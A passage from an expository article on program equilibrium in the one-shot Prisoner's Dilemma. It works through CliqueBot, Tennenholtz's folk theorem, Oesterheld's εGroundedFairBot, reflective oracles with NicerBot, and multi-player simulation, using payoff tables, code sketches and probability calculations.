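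The second attempt is to inspect the opponent's code rather than run it. The inspecting program edits a copy of the opponent, replacing every call to the inspecting program with C, and cooperates if it can establish that the edited copy never returns D. But an exploiter can call the inspecting program on DefectBot and cooperate only if the result is C. In the real game the call returns D, so the exploiter defects. In the edited copy the call has been replaced with C, so the copy cooperates and passes the check.

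The proposed remedy replaces only calls that compute how the inspecting program acts against this particular opponent. An opponent could still hide such a call by calling the inspecting program by a second name, so the language would have to forbid this. Interception at run time has a similar problem, because an opponent that contains its own interpreter may never make the call that the outer program is set to intercept.

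Even with these restrictions, two problems remain. First, when the inspecting program meets its own copy, it finds no calls to replace, because the copy also inspects and never runs its opponent. It can't establish that the copy returns C, so both defect. Second, the program correctly classifies BudgetBot as nice and cooperates with it, but if BudgetBot can't finish simulating the program within its one second, it defects and gets 4, although it wasn't designed to exploit anyone. Showing that an opponent would cooperate if it predicted cooperation is therefore not enough, because the opponent might not reach that prediction in the real game.

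### When self-simulation halts

Programs that call themselves are common and usually harmless. To compute the factorial of 4, a program can call itself to compute the factorial of 3 and multiply the result by 4. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) points out that Kleene's recursion theorem makes such programs possible in every standard programming language. They are possible even on Turing machines, which have no built-in way for a program to call itself.

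The factorial program halts because each call has a different input from the one before. The running-time argument rules out only a run that contains a complete run of the same program on the same input. A run on a different input can be shorter. For example, suppose a program runs its opponent against DefectBot instead of against itself. When it meets its own copy, it runs the copy against DefectBot, and the copy then runs DefectBot against DefectBot, which returns D immediately. The simulation halts and correctly shows how the copy treats DefectBot, but the copy may act differently in the real game.

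Giving each call a different input does not guarantee that a program halts. If the naive simulator added a space to its source before passing it on, it would never make the same call twice, but it would still never halt. A chain of calls is certain to end if some whole number gets smaller with each call and can't fall below zero. In the factorial program, this number is the input. In the programs of Cooper and colleagues, it is a "time step" that the outer program lowers for every program it simulates. Barasz and colleagues use a similar ordering for programs that search for proofs. Each program may consider only how its opponent behaves against it and against simpler programs. They compare this restriction to Bertrand Russell's theory of types.

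Van der Hoek and colleagues prove a corresponding result for their strategies. They draw an arrow from one decision to another if the second depends on the first. If the arrows never form a circle, there is exactly one coherent outcome, and a simple procedure finds it. The procedure first settles the decisions that depend on no others, then repeatedly settles those that depend only on decisions already settled. The arrows never form a circle in a repeated game where every condition refers only to earlier rounds. For instance, if both players start by cooperating and then copy each other's previous move, the only coherent outcome is cooperation in every round. In the one-round game between two naive simulators, each decision depends on the other, so the procedure cannot start.

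A program can also stop the regress with a branch that makes no call. The naive simulator could first compare the opponent's source with its own, cooperate if they match, and run the opponent only if they differ. This program halts against an exact copy of itself. But if two programmers write it independently and one adds a comment, the sources differ. The first version then runs the second, which runs the first, and the regress returns. εGroundedFairBot avoids this by taking its no-call branch at random, regardless of the opponent's source.

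## Cooperating only with an exact copy

A program can avoid the regress entirely if it reads its opponent's source and never runs it. CliqueBot compares that source with its own:

```
def CliqueBot(opponent_source):
    me = own_source()
    if opponent_source == me:
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

CliqueBot uses its own source code only to compare it with its opponent's. The comparison takes a finite number of steps, so CliqueBot halts against every opponent, even one that never halts. Barasz and colleagues chose the name because the program cooperates only with the "clique" of programs identical to it.

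### Two CliqueBots as an equilibrium

If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If player 2 switches to any other program *q*, the texts no longer match, so player 1's program defects. Player 2 then gets 1 if *q* defects and 0 if *q* cooperates, both less than 3. The same argument applies to player 1, so two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium.

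The proof works for any Prisoner's Dilemma. As Duclaux and colleagues note, a player who deviates gets at most the payoff for mutual defection, which is always lower than the payoff for mutual cooperation. With the standard payoffs, switching to any other program lowers the player's payoff by at least 2. The only best response to CliqueBot is therefore an exact copy of it.

Nakayama, in *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, adds the program to the payoff table as a third option:

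| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| **DefectBot** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Two DefectBots are still an equilibrium, but of the three programs only CliqueBot is evolutionarily stable, meaning that once almost everyone in a population uses it, a few players who use something else do worse. DefectBot is not stable because a few CliqueBots in a population of DefectBots do better than the DefectBots. In that population, both players earn 1 in any match that includes a DefectBot, but two CliqueBots earn 3 each when they meet.

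### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

Comparing code can support many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz's folk theorem shows that, in any game with finitely many players and actions, the possible payoffs are those that are both feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if the players can get them on average when each independently chooses actions with fixed probabilities. They are individually rational if each player gets at least their punishment payoff, which is the lowest payoff the other players can force on someone who makes the best possible reply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the punishment payoff is 1, because the harshest punishment is to defect and the best reply is also to defect.

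By the theorem, a program equilibrium can give the players certain payoffs exactly when those payoffs are feasible and individually rational. No equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma gives a player less than 1, because that player could get at least 1 by switching to DefectBot. To reach any payoffs the theorem allows, Tennenholtz has every player submit the same program, which contains the agreed probabilities for each player and the punishment for anyone who submits a different text.

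For example, suppose the players agree that player 1 will cooperate 60 per cent of the time and player 2 will always cooperate. They can both submit this program:

```
def UnequalBot(my_index, opponent_source):
    me = own_source()
    if opponent_source != me:
        return {"C": 0, "D": 1}
    if my_index == 1:
        return {"C": 0.6, "D": 0.4}
    return {"C": 1, "D": 0}
```

The program outputs probabilities, and the computer running the game then draws the action. Because both players submit the same text, the program also needs the number of the player it is acting for. Tennenholtz's language provides this number, here called `my_index`. Without it, two copies would output the same probabilities, and both players would get the same average payoff.

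A player receives 3 whenever the other cooperates, plus 1 whenever they themselves defect. If player 1 cooperates with probability *p* and player 2 with probability *q*, their average payoffs are

player 1: 3*q* + (1 − *p*),
player 2: 3*p* + (1 − *q*).

With *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 1, player 1 gets 3 + 0.4 = 3.4 and player 2 gets 1.8 + 0 = 1.8. Player 2 gets less, but if player 2 switched to any other program, player 1's program would always defect and player 2 would get at most 1. Player 1 would also get at most 1 by switching, so the agreement is an equilibrium.

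An equilibrium can also be unequal. The theorem allows any agreement that gives each player at least 1, the payoff from mutual defection. By the formulas, this means that neither player can cooperate more than three times as often as the other (*q* ≤ 3*p* and *p* ≤ 3*q*). In the most extreme case, player 1 cooperates a third of the time and gets about 3.67, while player 2 always cooperates and gets 1.

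With more than two players, the program checks the others' texts in order. When it finds the first text that differs from its own, it helps punish the player who submitted that text. This deters any single player from deviating, which is all a Nash equilibrium requires. But if players 1 and 2 both deviate, the remaining programs punish only player 1.

Similar folk theorems apply to repeated games, where players can punish a deviator in later rounds. Van der Hoek and colleagues point out that such punishment seems impossible in a game played only once. Programs can still punish a deviator in a single game because the deviation is visible in the submitted text before anyone acts.

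Cooper and colleagues state the theorem with the qualification "without correlation", because each program randomises independently. The theorem therefore doesn't cover arrangements like two drivers at a crossroads deciding who goes first by tossing one coin that both can see. The qualification makes no difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs, where the average payoffs depend only on how often each player cooperates.

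The theorem also doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will reach. Each division of the payoffs needs its own program text. If player 1 submits UnequalBot and player 2 submits CliqueBot, hoping for 3 each, both programs defect and both players get 1.

### One extra space

Even players who agree on 3 each still have to submit identical texts. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, the interview with Filan, Oesterheld gives two examples of how this can go wrong. One player might type an extra space, or might write the same rule in the opposite order:

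```
def CliqueBot(opponent_source):
    me = own_source()
    if opponent_source != me:
        return "D"
    return "C"
```

Two copies of this version cooperate, as do two copies of the original. But if the players submit different versions, both programs defect and each player gets 1 instead of 3. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) makes the same point about a changed comment. The two earliest versions of CliqueBot would not have recognised each other either. Howard wrote his in BASIC, while McAfee gave a formula in the language of recursion theory, according to *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues.

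Howard knew in 1988 that adding spaces to a program would make it a different "type", so a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would not cooperate with the altered version. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* explains that checking the other program's identity avoids circularity but also prevents cooperation with a different program that would make the same decisions.

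How much this matters depends on whether the players can talk beforehand. If they can, one player can send the other a text to submit, and neither will gain by breaking the agreement. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) judged the CliqueBot equilibrium unlikely to occur in practice because he thinks coordination is much harder when people write their programs independently, perhaps years apart, and when the programs do more than play one simple game.

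Brittleness also weakens the evolutionary argument for CliqueBot. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of different versions to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". Suppose there are *k* equally common versions. A program earns 3 when it meets its own version, which happens in 1 of every *k* games, and 1 otherwise, so it averages 1 + 2/*k*. With ten versions the average is 1.2, hardly better than the 1 it would earn if every program defected.

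### Accepting more than one text

One possible repair is to give the program a list of acceptable texts, but this can make it exploitable without gaining any cooperation. Suppose player 1 submits a program that cooperates with its own text and with CliqueBot's, and player 2 submits CliqueBot. Player 1's program cooperates, but CliqueBot defects because the texts differ, so player 1 gets 0 and player 2 gets 4.

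Listing a program is therefore safe only if that program will cooperate in return, which an existing CliqueBot never will. LaVictoire and colleagues conclude that lists don't solve the problem, because two programs can still cooperate only if their programmers anticipated each other.

Instead of a list, a program can use a rule that covers infinitely many texts. For example, it could delete all comments from both sources before comparing them. Nakayama generalizes this idea. A family consists of an ancestor program and descendants made by adding redundant instructions to it, and two programs are kin if they share an ancestor. A kin-recognition program cooperates with its kin and defects against everyone else. It can always determine in a finite number of steps whether an opponent is kin. Kinship is mutual, and any relative of a kin-recognition program is also a kin-recognition program, so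 these relatives always cooperate with each other and no outsider can exploit them.

Nakayama's programs cooperate despite differences that their family's rule allows, but programs from different families still defect against each other. If two programmers choose different rules for ignoring comments and spaces, for example, their programs will defect, just as two different CliqueBots would. Nakayama also considers a program that would cooperate with every kin-recognition program, whatever its family, but this is impossible because no program can determine in general whether another program recognises its kin.

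A looser test could check only for an agreed phrase. Filan took part in a tournament where many programs cooperated if the opponent's source contained a string that meant "I will cooperate with you". But a program can contain the string and still defect. Oesterheld recalled that the winner of an earlier tournament did this.

### Which changes are minor?

Defining a minor change to a program is hard, even though it seems obvious that an extra space is one and that a robust program should tolerate it. The program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent does. Vladimir Slepnev, who first proved that two copies of FairBot cooperate, wanted to say precisely why this kind of cooperation is more stable than CliqueBot's. One could call a change minor if the program still acts as before against every opponent. Slepnev noticed that CliqueBot then counts as equally stable by definition.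 The original cooperates with its own text, so any version with only a minor change also cooperates with that text.

Adding a space to CliqueBot changes which programs it cooperates with. The version with the extra space cooperates with the text that has the space and defects against the text that doesn't, while the original does the reverse. Filan observed the same thing about the version with the reordered if-clause. Both programmers had the same rule in mind, but their programs behave differently because "identical to me" refers to a different text in each.

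Some edits do preserve CliqueBot's behaviour, such as the comment that a programmer forgets to add to the quine's stored text. That edit has a worse result than the extra space:

| Edit | Edited program's action | Original's action | Payoffs (edited, original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space added, stored text updated | D | D | 1, 1 |
| Comment added, stored text not updated | C | D | 0, 4 |

Slepnev's definition therefore guarantees only that the edited program keeps cooperating with the original. It doesn't guarantee that the original will cooperate back.

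A better definition might be based on whether a program treats two opponents the same when they act the same. Cooper and colleagues count this consistency as an advantage of simulation-based programs. CliqueBot fails the test because it cooperates with its own copy but defects against the version with the forgotten comment, which acts exactly like the copy. But the test doesn't explain what is wrong in the usual example. The two versions that differ by a space act differently, so a program could pass the test and still treat them differently.

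Filan suggested starting from a simple program that is clearly impartial about its opponents' texts, then judging other programs by how they act against impartial ones. This would put the two versions of CliqueBot in the same group, since they differ only in how they treat each other's texts and their own. But it would also put DefectBot in that group, because CliqueBot defects against every program whose text differs from its own. A program that cooperated with the whole group would cooperate with DefectBot and get 0. Oesterheld replied that his joint work with Cooper and Conitzer uses a recursive definition of simulation-based programs to try to address some of these issues.

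Oesterheld accepts that robustness has no agreed formal definition. He used the phrase "robust program equilibrium" as the title of his 2018 article, but he says it names an intuition and can't be checked the way a Nash equilibrium can. When he and his co-authors presented their later work at a conference, a game theorist found it strange that they hadn't formalised the idea. One difficulty is that some changes to a program are only nearly harmless. If a program cooperates 95 per cent of the time instead of always, it's unclear how much its opponent should punish it, and the answer probably depends on the game.

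### Superrationality

The case for CliqueBot resembles Rapoport's argument that players who reason alike should cooperate. Hofstadter called this reasoning "superrationality". Howard cites Hofstadter's June 1983 column in *Scientific American*, so he knew of the idea when he published his program. Filan asked Oesterheld whether superrationality had inspired the first programs of this kind, and Oesterheld didn't know.

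As Filan noted, CliqueBot follows a rule its author wrote into the code rather than calculating expected payoffs. Being copies doesn't guarantee that two programs will cooperate, since two DefectBots are also copies of each other and both defect.

The case for submitting CliqueBot also needs much weaker assumptions than Hofstadter's argument for cooperation. Barasz and colleagues describe his claim that similar minds are enough for cooperation as controversial, to say the least. A critic can object that one player's choice has no effect on the other's, so defection is still dominant. This objection doesn't apply when choosing a program to submit against CliqueBot, which defects against anything but an exact copy of itself. A player who cares only about the effects of their own choice will therefore still submit a copy.

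Superrationality, if it worked, would allow cooperation with more opponents than CliqueBot's rule does. Hofstadter's argument applies to any two players who reason alike, whereas CliqueBot defects against an opponent that follows the same rule in slightly different code.

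## Simulation that stops at random

An extra space makes no difference to a program that runs its opponent's code instead of comparing it. But running the opponent brings back the regress, so the program needs some branch that makes no call. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld proposes taking that branch at random. His program, εGroundedFairBot, cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the opponent and copies its action:

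```
def EpsilonGroundedFairBot(opponent_source):
    me = own_source()
    if random() < epsilon:
        return "C"
    return run(opponent_source, me)
```

Each call to `random()` returns a new number between 0 and 1, so the program takes the first branch with probability ε. Without that branch, the program would be the naive simulator.

### A match between two copies

Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.05. Player 1's program might proceed as follows:

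1. Player 1's program draws 0.62, which is above 0.05, so it runs player 2's program.
2. The simulated copy of player 2's program draws 0.31 and runs player 1's program.
3. That copy draws 0.88 and runs player 2's program again.
4. The last copy draws 0.02 and returns C.

Each waiting call returns the C it receives, so player 1's program cooperates. Player 2's program makes its own draws in a separate run, and it also returns C, whether it stops at once or after 40 nested calls. The program defects only by copying a D, and neither copy can produce the first D, so two copies playing each other never defect.

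The chain of calls is still running after *n* draws with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.05, this is 36 per cent after 20 draws, 0.6 per cent after 100, and about one in five million after 300. The probability shrinks towards zero, so the program halts with probability 1. An endless run is still conceivable, just as a fair coin could keep landing tails forever, and there is no fixed limit on how long a run can take.

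In the example, player 1's program made three nested calls. A run makes at least *k* nested calls if its first *k* draws are all above ε, which has probability (1 − ε)ᵏ. Adding up these probabilities gives the mean number of nested calls:

(1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + (1 − ε)³ + … = (1 − ε)/ε.

With ε = 0.05, the mean number of nested calls is 0.95/0.05 = 19. About half of all runs make 13 or fewer, but long runs raise the mean.

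Stopping the regress was only half of the naive simulator's problem. Its code also left open which action two copies would take, because any probability of cooperating was consistent with copying. For two copies of εGroundedFairBot, the probability *p* must satisfy

*p* = ε + (1 − ε)*p*,

which simplifies to ε*p* = ε. If ε is above zero, the only solution is *p* = 1. The random branch therefore also selects the outcome. If the program defected outright with probability ε instead, the equation would be *p* = (1 − ε)*p*, and two copies would always defect.

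The two programs don't have to be identical. They can differ in spacing, comments or order of clauses, since neither program checks these. They can also use different values of ε, and Oesterheld pointed out in a 2022 note that only one value has to be above zero. The naive simulator (ε = 0) therefore halts and cooperates against εGroundedFairBot. In that pairing, only every second call can end the chain, so if εGroundedFairBot uses ε = 0.05, the mean number of nested calls is 38 or 39, depending on which program starts.

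Whether εGroundedFairBot halts still depends on its opponent. If the opponent runs forever on every input, εGroundedFairBot returns an action only when its first draw is below ε. The program game therefore still needs a rule for programs that don't halt.

### Why cooperating is the best reply

Suppose player 1 submits εGroundedFairBot and player 2 submits some other program, which halts and cooperates against εGroundedFairBot with probability *q*. The simulation gives player 2's program the same input as the real game does, so the simulated program also cooperates with probability *q*. Player 1's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*. Player 2 gets 3 whenever player 1's program cooperates, plus 1 whenever player 2's own program defects, so player 2's average payoff is

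3(ε + (1 − ε)*q*) + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*q*.

If ε is below 2/3, the payoff rises with *q*, so player 2 does best with *q* = 1, which gives a payoff of 3. If ε is exactly 2/3, player 2 gets 3 whatever *q* is. If ε is above 2/3, player 2 does better by defecting. With ε = 0.8, for example, DefectBot gets 3.4.

Cooperating costs player 2 the $1 that a defector takes, but it raises the probability of receiving $3 by 1 − ε, because player 1's program copies player 2's action except with probability ε. Cooperating is therefore worth the cost if 3(1 − ε) is at least 1, so the bound on ε is 2/3. Other payoffs would give a different bound. Two copies of εGroundedFairBot form a program equilibrium under the same condition, and so do two versions with different values of ε up to 2/3, as long as the values aren't both zero.

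### Results against DefectBot

DefectBot returns D whenever εGroundedFairBot runs it, so εGroundedFairBot cooperates only when its first draw is below ε. With ε = 0.05, the results are:

| Actions (εGroundedFairBot, DefectBot) | Probability | εGroundedFairBot's payoff | DefectBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, D | 0.05 | 0 | 4 |
| D, D | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.95 | 1.15 |

DefectBot exploits εGroundedFairBot in one game out of 20, so εGroundedFairBot is not strictly unexploitable. But a player who submits εGroundedFairBot against DefectBot gets only 0.05 less on average than one who submits DefectBot. Player 2 has no reason to submit DefectBot, since a cooperating program would get 3 instead of 1.15.

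The loss is also limited against every other opponent. When one player cooperates and the other defects, the defector gets 4 more than the cooperator, and otherwise their payoffs are equal. The opponent's average lead is therefore 4 times the difference between the two probabilities of cooperating, or

4(ε + (1 − ε)*q* − *q*) = 4ε(1 − *q*).

With ε = 0.05, no opponent can lead by more than 0.2 on average, and DefectBot leads by exactly that much. If the opponent tosses a fair coin, the simulated toss differs from the real one about half the time, but the errors go in both directions, so the opponent's average lead is only 0.1.

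### Why a hidden depth works

DepthBot also ended the regress, but its counter let the opponent identify the real game. In a match with εGroundedFairBot, the opponent's program receives the same input at every level, the source code of εGroundedFairBot. That input doesn't include the random draws that led to a simulation, so the opponent can't use it to cooperate in simulations and defect in the real game.

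Looking further down the chain doesn't help either. When two copies of εGroundedFairBot play each other, an average of 19 more nested calls follow a call that is about to make its first draw, whether that call is the real game or the hundredth simulation.

Cooper and colleagues therefore compare such programs to players in a repeated game with no known last round. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer study a related game in which the agents jointly watch nested simulations of their own situation before acting. They show that this game is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated version of the original game, even from the point of view of an agent that doesn't know whether it is inside one of the simulations.

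This protection can fail if a program measures how much memory the waiting calls occupy, since that may reveal that it is in the real game, just as a full allowance of gas does. Whoever runs the game has to hide such information at every level.

### Turning repeated-game strategies into programs

Oesterheld's program, εGroundedFairBot, resembles tit for tat, a strategy for playing the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly against the same opponent. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. In εGroundedFairBot, the random branch corresponds to the first round, and the opponent's simulated move corresponds to its previous move. The deepest call in a chain of simulations is round 1, each call above it is one round later, and the real game is the last round.

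Oesterheld generalises this to other strategies and other two-player games. The strategy, which he calls π, consists of a first move and a reply to each possible action by the opponent. The corresponding program is εGroundedπBot:

```
def EpsilonGroundedPiBot(opponent_source):
    me = own_source()
    if random() < epsilon:
        return first_move()
    previous = run(opponent_source, me)
    return reply(previous)
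```

If the first move is C and the reply repeats the opponent's action, this is εGroundedFairBot.

When two of these programs with the same ε play each other, a run makes exactly *k* nested calls with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵏ, and the real game then corresponds to round *k* + 1 of the repeated game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs, a player's expected payoff in the program game is therefore a weighted average of the payoffs in all the rounds of the repeated game. The first round has weight ε, the second has weight ε(1 − ε), and so on, so each round counts 1 − ε times as much as the one before.

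The payoffs against DefectBot fit this pattern too. A player who always defects against tit for tat gets 4 in the first round and 1 in every later round. With ε = 0.05, the weighted average is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15, which equals the payoff in the program game.

More generally, any program that cooperates with probability *q* against εGroundedπBot corresponds to a player in the repeated game who cooperates with probability *q* in every round. The strategy π responds to this player just as εGroundedπBot responds to the program, with weight ε on the first move and the remaining weight on a reply to an independent draw of the opponent's action. An opponent therefore can't get further ahead of εGroundedπBot than a player could get ahead of π. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld defined a strategy's exploitability as how much more the opponent can get than the player using it, and said that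 εGroundedπBot has the same exploitability as π.

The translation also works for games in which players can cooperate to different degrees. Oesterheld mentioned strategies that are always slightly more cooperative than the opponent, in the hope of gradually reaching a good outcome. Suppose each player can give the other between $0 and $10. A program could give nothing in the random branch and otherwise $1 more than the simulated opponent gave, up to $10. Two copies with ε = 0.05 would give about $7.60 each on average, because some chains of simulations stop before the gifts reach $10. With ε = 0.01, the average would be about $9.50.

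Some properties of a repeated game don't carry over, because the two programs draw the lengths of their chains separately. Suppose two players in a repeated game each cooperate first and then do the opposite of the other's previous move. Both cooperate in round 1, both defect in round 2, and their moves match in every later round. The corresponding programs cooperate after an even number of nested calls and defect after an odd number. One program's run may have an even number of calls and the other's an odd number, so the programs take different actions about half the time. This doesn't affect average payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs, but it would in a game where the players need to choose the same action.

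Some strategies can't be translated, because the simulation returns only one action by the opponent. Grim trigger cooperates until the opponent defects once and then defects forever, so it needs the whole history. Win-stay, lose-switch repeats its own previous move if the opponent cooperated and changes it if the opponent defected, so it needs both players' previous moves.

If a program simulated itself as well as its opponent to find its own previous move, each call would start two new calls with probability 1 − ε. With ε = 0.05, that is 1.9 new calls on average, so the calls would multiply faster than they stopped. Setting ε to ½ or more would prevent this, but as Filan remarked on AXRP, the program would then hardly be simulating. The same problem arises when a program has to simulate two or more opponents.

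### Reflective oracles and NicerBot

A program could consult a reflective oracle instead of simulating its opponent. Filan suggested this hypothetical device for the naive simulator, and *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines it precisely.

A question to the oracle consists of a program and a number *p* between 0 and 1. It asks whether the program cooperates with a probability greater than *p*. The program may act randomly and may consult the same oracle, but it must halt with probability 1. An oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions:

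- If the program cooperates with probability greater than *p*, the oracle answers yes.
- If the program cooperates with probability less than *p*, the oracle answers no.

If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may give either answer or choose between them at random.

Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program will cooperate with probability greater than ½, then defects if the answer is yes and cooperates if the answer is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program cooperates with probability exactly ½, and in that case the oracle is allowed to give either answer. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle exists that meets the conditions for all such programs at once.

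They use these oracles to build players who choose the action with the higher expected payoff, taking the other players' behaviour as given. They prove that such players always play a Nash equilibrium of the original game, and that every Nash equilibrium results from some reflective oracle. The only Nash equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection, so two of these players would both defect. Predicting a copy of oneself is therefore not enough for cooperation, which also depends on how the program uses the prediction.

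Jessica Taylor, one of the three authors, proposed a different use of the oracle in an online comment. Her program NicerBot cooperates unconditionally with probability ε, and otherwise matches its opponent's probability of cooperating. It can do this, roughly, by choosing *p* at random and asking the oracle whether that probability is greater than *p*. If the opponent cooperates 70 per cent of the time, the answer is yes for 70 per cent of the values of *p*.

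NicerBot acts with the same probabilities as εGroundedFairBot. Two copies always cooperate, and against DefectBot it cooperates with probability ε. NicerBot needs ε to guarantee that two copies cooperate. If ε were zero, each would only copy the other, and a reflective oracle could make both defect. With ε above zero, every reflective oracle has to make them cooperate. NicerBot doesn't need ε to stop a regress, since the oracle answers without simulating anything. Oesterheld mentions Taylor's comment in his article, and his program does the same thing with simulation instead of an oracle. A version of NicerBot that an ordinary computer can run had already appeared in an online discussion in 2013.

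The forum post *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* describes NicerBot as cooperating with a probability ε higher than the opponent's, and objects that it is not a best response to itself. Under the standard payoffs, the objection is correct. If the opponent cooperates with probability 1 − ε, this version always cooperates, so the opponent gets an average of 3 + ε, or 3.05 when ε = 0.05. A fully cooperative opponent would get only 3. Taylor's rule doesn't have this flaw, because it copies the opponent's defections 95 per cent of the time, even if they are rare.

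The post proposes an alternative in which each program receives a prediction of the opponent's action, the opponent's prediction of the program's own action, and so on, as a possibly infinite string of Cs and Ds. The program cooperates if the string is empty and otherwise copies its first letter. An empty string has probability 0 in the real game, but the sequence of predictions starts from it, as tit for tat starts from its first round. Two copies therefore always cooperate. The program is never more likely to cooperate than its opponent is, so DefectBot gains nothing from it, whereas εGroundedFairBot gives DefectBot an extra 3ε on average.

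A commenter on the post objects that an opponent could act like this program when the string is finite, and so look cooperative in every finite calculation, but defect in the real game, where the string is infinite. DepthBot has the same weakness, since its opponent can also recognise the real game from its input. The commenter also points out that real programs would have to produce the predictions themselves.

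Reflective oracles are also hard to obtain. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (2025), some are limit-computable, meaning that a program can keep revising its estimates of the oracle's answers so that they converge to the correct ones. But the program can't in general know how close its current estimates are. The paper also describes the assumption that all players share one oracle as hard to justify. Players with different reflective oracles could make different predictions about the same match. εGroundedFairBot, by contrast, needs only a source of random numbers and a computer that can run its opponent.

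### The cost of a small ε

A smaller ε gives less away to DefectBot but makes runs longer:

| ε | Mean nested calls between two copies | εGroundedFairBot's payoff against DefectBot | DefectBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 0.999 | 1.003 |

If both players were certain to submit εGroundedFairBot, they would have no reason to choose a small ε. Two copies always get 3 each, and with ε = 0.5 they need only one nested call on average. A small ε helps only against opponents that defect, and each further reduction helps less while the mean number of calls keeps growing. Lowering ε from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the expected payoff against DefectBot by 0.04 per game and makes the average run against a copy about five times as long.

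A smaller ε makes εGroundedFairBot more cautious, but the resulting longer runs can also prevent cooperation with opponents that have a time limit. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* points out that BudgetBot can reach its one-second limit against εGroundedFairBot and defect. Suppose one second is enough for 20 of εGroundedFairBot's draws. BudgetBot then cooperates only if one of those draws is below ε. The probability of this is 64 per cent with ε = 0.05 but only 18 per cent with ε = 0.01. Each player's average payoff falls from about 2.3 to about 1.4.

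Filan suggested on AXRP that it is somewhat wasteful for two programs to keep calling each other until one happens to stop. Oesterheld largely agreed and proposed a compiler that analyses the two programs before running them. If the compiler recognises two εGroundedπBots, it can draw the length of the chain directly from the known probabilities. It then takes the first move of whichever program would have stopped and applies the replies in order. For two copies of εGroundedFairBot, it can skip these steps, because the first move is always C and every reply repeats it.

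Filan suggested comparing the texts first. The program would cooperate immediately if the opponent's source matched its own or that of the standard εGroundedFairBot, and would otherwise proceed as usual. An extra space would still make the comparison fail, but the program would then fall back on simulation and cooperate anyway. The space would only add some computing time, whereas it makes two versions of CliqueBot defect, and each player loses $2.

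Both shortcuts save time only against opponents that somebody anticipated. Oesterheld's compiler would recognise more variations than a comparison of texts, because it could ignore spaces and comments, but it would still look only for particular patterns. Against an unfamiliar opponent, a program would still have to run the whole chain. To avoid that, it would need a more general way to predict what an opponent will do by examining the opponent's code.

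## Simulating several programs, oneself among them

When ε is small, a program that simulates two opponents, or its opponent and itself, starts new runs faster than old ones stop. It still halts occasionally, and one can calculate exactly how often.

### Two more runs each time

Suppose three programs each cooperate outright with probability ε and otherwise run both of the others. A run halts if it stops at once, or if it starts two runs and both of those halt. If *h* is the probability that a run halts, then

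*h* = ε + (1 − ε)*h*².

This equation has two solutions, *h* = 1 and *h* = ε/(1 − ε), and the smaller one is correct. Cooper and colleagues show this by counting levels of simulation. With ε = 0.05, 5 per cent of runs finish without any nested runs, 5.24 per cent finish within one level, and 5.26 per cent finish within two. The figure never exceeds 0.05/0.95, or 1 in 19, however many levels are allowed. A match needs all three programs to halt, so only one match in 6,859 produces a result.

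With ε = 0.05, the average number of runs nearly doubles at each level and reaches 6.9 at the third. The runs are sure to end only if ε is at least ½. At exactly ½, each level has one run on average, and the runs are still sure to end, although their average total number is infinite.

### Who defected first?

A program can avoid the problem by simulating just one of the other players, chosen at random. This works in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma where each cooperator gives 1 to every player, including itself, and each defector keeps 2. Suppose every program copies the player it simulates. If one player instead always defects and ε is 0.05, each of the others defects about 90 per cent of the time. The defector gains 1 by defecting but loses about 1.8 because the others defect in response.

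In that game it doesn't matter who started, because a player who defects punishes everyone. Cooper and colleagues also describe a game in which it does matter. Players 2 and 3 can each either cooperate, which gives 3 to each of the three players, or defect, which gives 8 to the defector alone. Player 1 can do nothing or fine one of them by moving 3 from that player to the other.

| Actions | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
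|---|---|---|---|
| Players 2 and 3 cooperate, no fine | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Player 2 defects, no fine | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| Player 2 defects, player 3 retaliates, no fine | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| The same, and player 1 fines player 2 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| The same, and player 1 fines player 3 | 0 | 11 | 5 |

Player 2 gains 5 by defecting. Player 3's retaliation takes back 3 and a fine takes another 3, so player 2 is worse off only if both happen. If player 1 fines the wrong player, player 2 keeps the full gain and player 3 is fined for retaliating.

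If player 1's program simulates only player 3 and the simulation returns a defection, the result doesn't show whether player 3 started it or was retaliating against player 2. Adjusting how often the program simulates each player doesn't help. To deter player 2, its probability of simulating player 2 would have to be at least ⅔ higher than its probability of simulating player 3, but deterring player 3 would require the reverse. The program needs information about what both players did, and in what order.

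### Making all the simulations stop together

Cooper and colleagues' solution depends on where a program gets its random numbers. The programs described so far call `random()` whenever they need one. Cooper and colleagues instead make each program deterministic and give it an endless list of random numbers as part of its input. A program that runs another program must supply the other program's list, so it can control when that program stops.

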